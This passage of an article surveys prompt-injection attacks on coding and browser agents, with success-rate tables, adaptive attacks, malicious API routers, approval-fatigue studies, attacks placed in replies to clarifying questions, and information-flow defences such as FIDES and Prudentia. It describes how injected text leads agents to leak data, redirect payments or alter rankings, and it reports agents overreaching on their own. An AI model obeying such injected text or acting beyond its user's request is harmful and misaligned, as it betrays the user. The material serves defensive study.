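An evaluation published in August 2026 made a similar comparison with models that resist injection better. Anthropic commissioned it from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which wrote 72 scenarios and kept them from Anthropic. An attack counted as successful if the agent took an action, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud, that could have caused irreversible harm outside the test. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times for each combination of model and permission mode, for a total of 720 runs per combination.

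Claude Code and Codex used the same browser tools, built for the study, so the results do not include the safeguards in either company's own browser extension. The Claude models ran at high reasoning effort and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at the maximum.

| Model and program | Permission mode | Success rate | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full Access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |
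| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | bypassPermissions | 0.09% on average | 2 of 2,160 |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 2,160 |

Anthropic published the rates, and the counts follow from them.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, automated review reduced successful attacks from 137 to 42, or by 69%. The 137 successes must have come from at least 14 of the 72 scenarios, and the 42 from at least five. If the actual numbers of scenarios were close to these minimums, the size of the reduction depends on a small number of scenarios.

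For the Claude models, the permission setting could hardly have mattered, because there were only two successful attacks to prevent. Even if auto mode had no effect, there was a one-in-four chance that both would occur in the unchecked runs. The test therefore cannot show how well auto mode stops an attack once the model has obeyed it. Even a check that missed 7% of harmful actions would have let through an average of only 0.14 attacks in 2,160 runs.

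Even with no successes observed, the true success rate could be slightly above zero. If that rate is p and the n runs are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. A common upper bound on p is the largest value that keeps this chance at 5% or more. This bound is 0.42% for one model's 720 runs and 0.14% for the 2,160 runs of all three models.

But ten runs of the same scenario are not ten independent trials, since an attack that fails once against a model will often fail again. Counting each scenario once gives n = 72 and an upper bound of 4.1% on the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed. Pooling the three models does not lower this bound, because all three faced the same 72 scenarios. The difference between 0.14% and 4.1% matters considerably for an agent that reads outside text all day.

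The effect of approval depends on how often the model obeys, since a check lowers the success rate from q to q × c.

| Model | Without review | With automated review | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 in six coding agents | 95.6% | 29.2% | 66.4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% | 13.2 points |
| Three Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% | 0% | 0.09 points |

Review cut the attacker's successes by about 69% in both of the first two rows, but the match is a coincidence because the reviewers, tasks and scoring methods differed. In absolute terms, the reduction was five times as large for GLM-5.2 as for GPT-5.6 Sol. At least against attacks of this kind, turning review off is reckless with GLM-5.2 but adds only a small risk with GPT-5.6 Sol.

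The modes differ in more than approval. Claude Code's auto mode scans what the agent reads, so it may lower q as well as c. Codex's Full Access may remove file and network limits along with the reviewer, which would give the agent access to more.

Comparisons between the two companies' models are weaker than comparisons between modes. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that it left out of the results. Those attacks might work better on newer Claude models than on a model from OpenAI, which would make Claude's results more impressive. Or Anthropic may have trained the newer models to resist the weaknesses the attacks exploited. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, indirect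 injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time, less often than in either mode here.

### An attack built for auto mode

In August 2026, Johann Rehberger, an outside security researcher, reported an attack on auto mode that works 80% of the time, according to Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). Willison had earlier written that Anthropic was making "big claims" about prompt injection based on the Trajectory Labs evaluation.

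Chance doesn't explain the difference between the two results, since 80% is far above the most cautious upper bound of 4.1%. They can both be correct because Trajectory Labs averaged over 72 attacks that nobody had adapted to auto mode or to the models it tested, while Rehberger measured a single attack designed to get past the check. If an attacker tries 100 ideas, and one works 80% of the time while the rest never work, the average success rate is 0.8%, but the attacker will then use the one that works.

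*BrowseSafe++* (2026) found that prompt injections succeeded far more often when they were adapted to the model. It tested seven models as browser agents on 1,024 tasks, starting with a fixed injection and revising it until it succeeded, up to 64 times. The attack success rate rose from 2.05% to 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5, which was also in the Trajectory Labs evaluation, and from 0.49% to 65.23% for GPT-5.5. Adaptation also changed how the models ranked. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower rate than Sonnet 5 under the fixed injection (0.59%) but a higher one after adaptation (78.81%).

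Attack success also depended on the attacker's goal. Adapted attacks made Sonnet 5 give the attacker's answer in 40.57% of cases, but made it change something in an application in only 7.90%. A permission mode can help only with application changes, because an agent that tells its user something false takes no action for the user to approve.

The Trajectory Labs figures are probably the better guide for a user who encounters only ordinary malicious pages. But an attacker can benefit from a tailored attack without targeting a particular user. When millions of sessions start in the same mode with the same classifier, an attacker who gets past the classifier once can reuse the attack until the developer fixes the weakness.

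*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied routers, which are services that pass messages between an agent and the company that runs its model. A malicious router can insert a harmful tool call into the model's reply. This differs from prompt injection because the model never chose the action. Across ten permission settings in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, the agents blocked none of the inserted calls. Requests for automated review passed through the same router, so the attacker could tamper with those too. Claude Code's plan mode failed instead because it told the model not to make changes, but no program enforced that rule. When Fu and colleagues connected Claude Code directly to a reviewing model, it blocked 39 to 64% of the calls.

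### Reach in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's system cards, which report on the testing of its new models, give separate prompt injection results for different environments. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. But when the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

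If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would have reached 86% after ten attempts. The actual rate rose much more slowly, which means that some scenarios were easy to attack and others were nearly immune. This is a good reason to count scenarios as well as runs. The final percentages equal 11/14 and 8/14, so there may have been as few as 14 scenarios.

The comparison changes much more than reach, so it can't establish that wider reach made Opus 4.6 easier to hijack. A coding agent reads text, while a computer-use agent interprets screenshots, and the tasks and attacks also differ. A computer-use agent doesn't necessarily have more power either, since a coding agent with a command shell may be able to delete files, install programs and send data. Attack success rates also don't measure the size of the loss, which reach affects most directly.

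Newer models have largely closed the gap without any reduction in reach. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results from April 2026, gives these rates for attacks without safeguards:

| Model | Computer use, one attempt | Browser use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 80.41% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 55.41% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.68% |

In the browser, safeguards alone reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 to 7.43%, but Mythos Preview had a lower rate without any safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%.

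Coding no longer stands out as the safe environment. According to Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against Fable 5. Coding has not necessarily become more dangerous, since these attacks may be harder to resist than the ones that failed against Opus 4.6. Still, the results suggest that the earlier contrast between the two environments came more from the model's training and the choice of attacks than from the environments themselves.

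### Changing reach alone

Zhu and colleagues ran a cleaner test, because they kept the model, task and attack the same while switching individual restrictions on and off. They tested each restriction on its own set of two to four tasks, so the results with a restriction on and off can be compared with each other, but not with the results for other restrictions.

| Restriction on the agent | Harmful effects without it | With it | Task checks passed without it | With it |
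| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No unapproved network access | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Only listed commands allowed | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Dangerous commands banned | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Only some file locations allowed | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Only some external tools allowed | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |

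The set argument predicts this result when the model obeys most injections and the checks ignore the source of an instruction. Every restriction reduced what the attacker achieved, so removing any of them would increase exposure.

How much a restriction interfered with the user's task depended on whether the task needed the same capability as the attack. In one task, the agent had to install software packages from an online registry, and the installation secretly sent data to the attacker. Cutting off the network stopped the leak in every run of Claude Code, but it also stopped the installation. Banning dangerous commands, by contrast, slightly improved the agents' work, because some of the attacks had spoiled the files the user wanted.

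Some restrictions blocked less than their names suggest. When Qwen Code could run only listed commands, it refused to run the attacker's program directly but later ran it through a permitted Python interpreter. The user's task didn't require that program, since the agent completed the same task in another run without using it. Limits on file locations prevented every harmful effect in Codex but none in Claude Code, where the rate of harmful effects was 97.5% with and without them. Users who turn on such a setting may therefore think they have blocked an action that the agent can still take another way.

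## Experiments on asking a person before acting

Limiting an agent's latitude by having it check with its user more often does not always reduce its exposure to prompt injection. Asking the user to approve actions stops some harmful ones, but in the largest study it stopped so few that removing the approval step would have made little difference. Asking a clarifying question when a request leaves something out can even help an attacker who can write part of the answer.

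### A dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code, it published an experiment comparing people with the mode's classifier, which reviews risky actions in the user's place. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

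The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests closely after approving many harmless ones. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been working faster or less carefully from the start.

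The chance that the check fails (c in the expected-loss formula) was about 0.86 for the testers and 0.11 for the classifier. If these were the only checks, removing the testers would raise the expected loss by about 16% (1 ÷ 0.864 = 1.16), or by only 5% late in a session. Removing the classifier would multiply the loss by nine. The symmetry claim holds in both cases, but removing a tired reviewer adds very little exposure.

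Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have helped little. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to spot. Testers stopped 5% of them, compared with 15% of those the classifier caught.

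The experiment has several limits. The testers were not protecting their own projects, and approving the command never ran it, so having nothing at stake could explain much of their poor result. The commands were also generally dangerous ones, not ones produced by prompt injections, which often resemble the user's task. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the article announcing the new default.

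### Approval rates in real use

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in its August article that they approved 97%. Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that many people approve by reflex.

An approval rate can't establish that users are inattentive without information about how many requests deserved approval. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of requests. The rise from 93% to 97% could also have other causes, such as better agents or cautious users switching to auto mode. The tester study is stronger evidence of inattention because every tester faced one command that they should have refused.

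Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, people may choose manual approval for riskier work, so the approval method may not explain the difference.

Careful review may still be useful despite these results. In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who manually approves every action with care. The August experiment measured testers' average performance, and the average tester did not review carefully enough.

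### Fewer, larger decisions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people pay more attention when they make one decision about a whole task than dozens about its steps.

But someone may reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they have a security concern. Plans also give people more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that plans and previews of file edits are the most informative, while most prompts in existing products show a raw command on a single line. The high rejection rate might come from better information rather than fewer decisions.

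A plan also has a weakness against prompt injection because the user usually approves it before the agent has read the web page or email that contains the attack. Approval then protects the user only if a program keeps the agent to the plan, as DRIFT does, or asks the user again when the agent departs from it.

Reviewers of larger decisions can become less strict too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from coding agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in reviewers' earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%.

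The pull requests barely changed in size, and approval of human-written ones in the same projects fell over the same months. This suggests that reviewers had not simply become more lenient about all code. But the agents may have improved, which would justify higher approval and fewer comments, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality to rule this out. Even in the last tenth of reviews, the approval rate was far below 97%, so reviewers of whole code changes still asked for changes or withheld approval much more often than people answering individual prompts.

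One experiment found that asking people about fewer actions did not improve their scrutiny. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group decided on every action. For another group, a language model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overstepped.

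The first group blocked 59.6% of the overreach and the second 53.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The second group did no better even though it had almost half as many prompts and most of them deserved refusal. But both sessions were short, so fatigue may not have had time to make much difference.

A third group wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was ready to act. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, the group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Yan could not determine why they approved so much.

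The overreach in this study was often mild and came from the agent itself, with no attacker involved. In the group that decided on everything, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% let the agent post publicly that they were travelling. Participants therefore distinguished between actions and may have welcomed some that counted as overreach.

Software practitioners also describe approving requests out of fatigue. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. They also cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single confirmation at the end. That preference doesn't show which arrangement catches more attacks.

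Reducing the number of prompts also requires deciding which actions can go ahead without one. In simulations of reviewers who tire, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) finds that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter. When the simulated system asked only about large payments and had no limit on the total, an attacker could always get around the check by splitting a payment into small pieces. Adding a limit on the total stopped the attack every time.

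### What the approval request shows

A person can read a request carefully and still lack the information needed to refuse it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code the script contains run.

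Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to give the person approving an action better information, in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one example, a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals but no individual invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks innocent, so nothing in the request reveals that the file contains invoices.

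Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the volunteer received | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action and its details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
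| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last display stated that the attachment came from raw invoices and that sending it would give them to the auditor. It did not label the action a violation. People given better information approved harmful requests less than half as often, but they took twice as long to decide and refused slightly more harmless requests. Most of the reduction in harmful approvals came simply from providing the facts. Organising the facts around their consequences may have reduced approval further, but the effect was uncertain, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 percentage points to an increase of 3.8.

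Even with the short description, these volunteers stopped 45% of harmful requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The studies differed in many ways, but one likely reason is that the volunteers' only job was to review requests, half of which were harmful. Anthropic's testers were busy coding and had a single dangerous command to catch. Ordinary users are more like the testers, since they rarely encounter attacks and have other work to do. The 24.2% is therefore probably too optimistic for everyday use, though better information may well help there too.

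### Working with a hijacked agent

People can also fail to notice an attack when no approval prompt appears. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people carry out realistic tasks with agents the researchers had compromised. In one scenario, a hidden note in a job applicant's CV changed the agent's ranking of the candidates. Five of the nine scenarios used indirect prompt injection, and the other four involved tampering with the agent's memory or tools.

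After the tasks, Li and colleagues asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual. With only a general warning at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure". This rose to 20.0% with a reminder beside every response, and to 25.0% when an alert interrupted people at suspicious output. Even with these interruptions, three quarters of people reported nothing unusual. Participants with technical expertise did no better than the rest. The study measured whether people noticed a problem, so the figures do not show how many would have refused a harmful action.

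Supervision worked better against dark patterns, which are web designs that push users into choices they might not otherwise make. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people were less likely to fall for these designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. But they were also less aware of them, because they concentrated on the path the agent had chosen. A person who watches only that path may miss an injection elsewhere on the page.

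### ASPI: an attack in the answer to a question

An approval request needs only a yes or no, but a clarifying question brings new text into the agent's prompt. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attackers could exploit this.

The researchers built 728 scenarios from AgentDojo's user tasks and attacker goals. In each, they removed one detail that the agent could not find on its own, so that "When is my next Yoga Class?" became "When is my next Class?" The agent had a tool for asking the user, and a language model wrote the user's reply. In the attack condition, the reply supplied the missing detail but also included the attacker's goal, such as emailing everyone the user was meeting that day, worded to sound like a casual part of the user's message.

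For comparison, Sehwag and colleagues gave the agent the complete request and put the same attacker goal in ordinary tool output, keeping the task, accounts and scoring the same. The ten models they tested asked a question in 54% to 81% of scenarios. They counted only those scenarios when measuring attacks in the reply.

The attack success rate rose for nine of the ten models, often by a large amount. For OpenAI's o3, it rose from 1.8% to 34.0%. For the tenth model, Claude Opus 4.7, it stayed at about 2%. Claude's result shows that a model can ask for more information without becoming easier to hijack through the reply, at least with attacks like these.

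### The agent's state and the reply channel

Asking a question puts the agent in a different state, in which it is waiting for information before continuing, and opens a new channel for text to reach it. To separate these effects, Sehwag and colleagues added a condition in which the agent asked its question but the attack still arrived in ordinary tool output. The state effect is the change in attack success from ordinary execution to this condition. The channel effect is the further change when the attack moves from tool output to the reply.

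| Model | Success through tool output, complete request | Success through the reply | State effect (points) | Channel effect (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% | −4.6 | +50.9 |
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% | −1.2 | +32.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% | +5.0 | +28.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7% | 42.2% | −2.5 | +27.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.4% | 77.3% | −16.1 | +26.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.9% | 63.2% | −7.8 | +26.4 |
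| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 24.3% | +2.3 | +20.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 12.0% | 0.0 | +12.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 4.9% | +0.2 | +4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.1% | 2.2% | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The two effects don't always add up to the difference between the success rates, because the first column covers all 728 scenarios and the effects cover only those in which the model asked. For Kimi K2.5, the matched increase was 46.3 points, while the two columns differ by 52 points.

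The state effect was clearly positive only for the two Gemini models. It was negative for Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, and too small to distinguish from chance for the other five. Asking a question did not generally make models more willing to obey text in a web page or email, and most of the added danger came from the reply channel.

Some of this channel effect may come from the wording. The replies answered the agent's question in the style of a chat message, whereas the attacks in tool output followed AgentDojo's usual procedure. Since models often rely on a passage's style to judge its source, an attack written like a user's message might also work better than the usual ones in a web page. ASPI did not test the same wording in both places.

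In another condition, the attacker's goal appeared directly in a user message. Claude Opus 4.7 carried it out in 75.7% of cases when given a complete request and in 58.3% after asking a question. When software labels an attacker's text as the user's, the fault lies with the software rather than the model.

The agents usually asked sensible questions, but asking for the right detail did not prevent the attacks. Many agents completed both the user's task and the attacker's, so a user who checked only whether the requested task was complete could miss the attack.

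### What the two defences achieved

Sehwag and colleagues tried two defences on the Gemini models. A prompt guard removed suspicious passages from user messages and tool outputs while trying to keep the missing detail. A tool filter removed tools the task did not seem to need, but always kept the one for asking questions.

| Model | Defence | Attacks in the reply that succeeded | Tasks completed after a harmless reply |
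| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 35.7% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Prompt guard | 27.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Tool filter | 23.9% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 24.3% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Prompt guard | 12.3% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tool filter | 19.3% | 68.8% |

The prompt guard halved the attack success rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro but also blocked nearly half of the tasks the model would otherwise have completed. The tool filter interfered much less with the user's work, but it chose the tools after the reply arrived, so the attacker's text could influence which tools seemed necessary. It also could not remove a tool that both the user and the attacker needed. Sehwag and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to either defence, so a determined attacker might succeed more often than in these tests.

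### Who can write the answer

Every attack in the reply condition requires the attacker to get text into the answer. Sehwag and colleagues suggest three ways this could happen. The user might consult a document that the attacker has altered and pass on its instructions. The agent might ask its question in a shared channel, such as a Slack conversation, where other people or programs can reply. Or the attacker might tamper with software that carries the answer back to the agent.

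The first of these seems least likely to produce the replies in ASPI. A user who was asked which class they meant would have to pass on the attacker's instruction to email everyone they were meeting that day. They might do this if they pasted a long passage without reading it, but most people would probably just type "yoga". The other two are more plausible because the user doesn't have to read the attacker's text at all. Asking by email is especially risky because an attacker may be able to forge a reply.

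ASPI measures how often an injection succeeds once it is in the reply, not how often attackers can put one there. For o3, an injection in the reply was about 19 times as likely to succeed as one in tool output (34.0 ÷ 1.8). If attackers reached one reply for every 19 tool outputs, the two channels would produce about the same number of successful attacks. Attackers should reach far fewer replies than that in a private chat where only the user can type, but they might reach more in a busy shared channel.

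The comparison with a complete request also leaves out the agent's main alternatives to asking, guessing or looking for the answer elsewhere. Sehwag and colleagues excluded runs in which the agent didn't ask, so ASPI cannot show whether guessing would have been safer. Asking can remove an opportunity for attack when the agent would otherwise take a detail from outside content. For example, if an agent asks its user for a supplier's account number instead of copying it from an emailed bill, a doctored bill can't redirect the payment, provided the user checks the number independently.

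The risk therefore comes mainly from treating whatever returns through the reply channel as the user's words. The evidence gives little reason to think that asking is itself dangerous. A developer can reduce the risk by accepting answers only through an interface the user controls, and only of the kind the question needs. Dates and times made up 26% of the details missing from ASPI's requests. For those questions, a date and time picker would leave an attacker nowhere to write an instruction.

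## Tracking where data came from so that the agent can act alone

A date picker protects an agent because a program, rather than the model, limits what can come back through the reply channel. Some developers apply the same idea to everything an agent reads. Their software records where each piece of data came from and uses that record to decide which actions need the user's approval. The agent can then do more on its own without giving strangers' emails more influence over it. These systems are the main evidence against the strong form of the symmetry claim, but the claim still holds when the user wants outside text to decide what the agent does.

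### Labels and two policies

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and passes the label on to everything derived from that data. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance tracking in agents, traces the idea to research on conventional software in the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues adapted it to language model agents in FIDES, a system they built at Microsoft and described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

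One label records whether an outsider could have influenced the data. The user's request is trusted, and an email from a stranger is untrusted. When a model combines several pieces of data, the result takes the lowest trust level among them, so a summary of nine trusted emails and one stranger's email is untrusted. The rule is cautious because the software can't determine which parts of the input the model used.

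A second label lists who may read the data. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read a report, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a note, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Before each tool call, an ordinary program checks the labels against two policies:

- A consequential action, such as a payment, may run only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context, which means that everything in the model's prompt at that point was trusted.
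- The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

Suppose an agent reads the hidden sentence about the signed contracts and obeys it. Reading the sentence has made the agent's context untrusted, so the program blocks the email whatever the model outputs. The rule about readers would also block it, because the outside address is not on the contracts' list. But that rule alone would still let the attacker, for example, have the agent delete files or send the contracts to a colleague who is already allowed to read them.

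If the labels are right, the chance that the checks fail (c in the expected-loss formula) falls to zero for every action the policies cover, even if the model is as easy to fool as before (q is unchanged).

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Simple labelling makes an agent nearly useless for email because the agent loses its power to act as soon as it opens one message from a stranger, as it would under Biba's low-water mark policy.

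In 2023, Willison proposed a way around this, the Dual LLM pattern, which divides the work between two models. The planner chooses the actions and never reads untrusted text, while the quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Whenever a tool returns something untrusted, the surrounding program stores it under a name and gives the planner only the name.

Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise the last three emails and send the summary to Anna on Slack. The planner calls the email tool, and the program stores the messages as EMAILS. The planner then calls the quarantined model to summarise EMAILS, and the program stores the result as SUMMARY. Next, the planner writes a call that sends SUMMARY to Anna, and the program replaces the name with the text only when it runs the call. The text of the emails and the summary never enters the planner's context, so that context is still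 trusted and the message can go out without approval.

A hidden instruction in one of the emails can still spoil the summary. In an example from Costa and colleagues, it makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. But the instruction can't change the recipient or add another action, because it never reaches the model that chooses them.

### How CaMeL and FIDES differ

In 2025, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL, which also uses this two-model design. CaMeL's planner writes its whole plan as a program at the start, based on the user's request, so nothing the agent reads afterwards can add a step.

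FIDES's planner chooses one action at a time. The surrounding program hides a result only if showing it would lower the trust level of the planner's context, so the planner can read trusted results and adjust to them. The planner can also open a hidden result when it has to, but its context then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks most consequential actions after that.

FIDES is therefore more flexible. An agent can read a stranger's message if it only needs to answer the user's question, because answering is not a consequential action. But the planner may also open a message it did not need to read, and then be unable to finish the task.

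### Paying a bill from a file

The request "pay the attached bill" leaves the amount and the account number open. This is how the labels change when FIDES handles it:

| Step | What the planner receives | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user asks the agent to pay the bill | The request | Trusted |
| The planner opens the file | The name BILL | BILL is untrusted |
| The quarantined model finds the account number and amount | The names ACCOUNT and AMOUNT | Both are untrusted |
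| The planner calls the payment tool with ACCOUNT and AMOUNT | A confirmation, if the policy allows the payment | The decision is trusted, but the details are untrusted |

If an attacker has added a command to the bill, such as "change the user's password", it has no effect because the planner never reads it and the quarantined model has no tool that could carry it out.

If the attacker has changed the account number instead, the general policy that Costa and colleagues describe blocks the payment, because it requires the details of a consequential action to be trusted too. For their tests on AgentDojo, they used a looser version that checks only whether the planner made the decision in a trusted context, so it lets the payment go through to the attacker's account.

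Like auto mode's classifier, neither version can tell a genuine bill from a doctored one. Labels record where an account number came from, and a genuine supplier's number comes from outside just as a doctored one does, so both bills get the same labels.

### What the checks cost FIDES

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a fixed attack. The attack succeeded 152 times against an unprotected agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policies off. With the policies on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and counted none. They also did not count attacks that only change what the agent tells its user, such as making it praise a particular hotel.

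Better wording helps an attacker less here than against a filter or a trained model, because the policies do not depend on wording. The attacker has to find a route that the labels or policies miss.

The main drawback is that agents finish fewer tasks. The table shows completion rates without attacks for agents running on OpenAI's o1, and the share of tasks in which the agent must read tool results to decide what to do.

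| Workplace | No policy checks | Labels, nothing hidden | FIDES | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% | 5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 10% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% | 44% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% | 43% |

FIDES completed about 19 percentage points fewer tasks than the agent without checks, on an average that weights each workplace by its number of tasks. The gap was 30 points with GPT-4o, which often confused the names of hidden results.

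The losses are largest in banking and Slack, where the agent most often has to read something to find out what to do. Many banking tasks require it to open a file and follow the instructions inside. Once the planner reads the file, the policy blocks the payment or change of address the file calls for, so FIDES protects the user on such tasks mostly by stopping the agent from doing them. These are the action-open tasks on which attackers did best in AutoDojo.

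In one case, the agent finished a task that Costa and colleagues had expected the policy to block. The user had asked it to change a password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The transaction amounts and dates were trusted, but the descriptions were not. The agent judged by the amounts alone and never opened the descriptions, so its context remained trusted and it could change the password.

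### Counting the approvals an agent needs

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair to systems like FIDES because they set a protected agent with no human help against an unprotected one with unlimited help. The paper puts the reported loss of completed tasks at up to 30%, but notes that an unprotected agent would not be allowed to act alone in practice. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, asks the user to approve every tool call that does more than read.

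They propose two measures that count the help. Let v(τ) be the number of tool calls in a run τ that break the policy and so need a person's decision. For n tasks with runs τ₁ to τₙ:

- human-in-the-loop load = the sum of v(τᵢ) over all completed tasks;
- TCR@k = the share of the n tasks that the agent completes with v(τᵢ) ≤ k.

TCR stands for task completion rate. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks, completes three of them with 0, 1 and 4 human decisions, and fails the fourth. Its load is 5. Its TCR@0 is 25%, its TCR@1 is 50%, and its TCR@4 is 75%.

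Kolluri and colleagues measured both without attacks and assumed the person would approve each action in a successful run. They left failed runs out of the load because a real user would probably give up on them. An agent can therefore get a low load by failing the tasks that need the most approvals, so the load is meaningful only alongside the completion rate.

### Prudentia

FIDES doesn't give its planner the policies, so the planner can break them unnecessarily. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planner the label of its context and the policy that applies to each tool. Before opening a hidden result, the planner must give a reason and list the actions it plans to take afterwards.

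Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which means relabelling it as trusted. The planner can then read the data without losing its ability to act. The planner asks only when it expects to need consequential actions later. In one run, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link from an email. The planner only had to report what it found, so it opened both without asking the user for anything.

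The table shows the results on AgentDojo. Each cell gives the load, followed by the share of tasks completed with no human decisions (TCR@0).

| Model | Approval for every consequential action | Labels, nothing hidden | FIDES | Prudentia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
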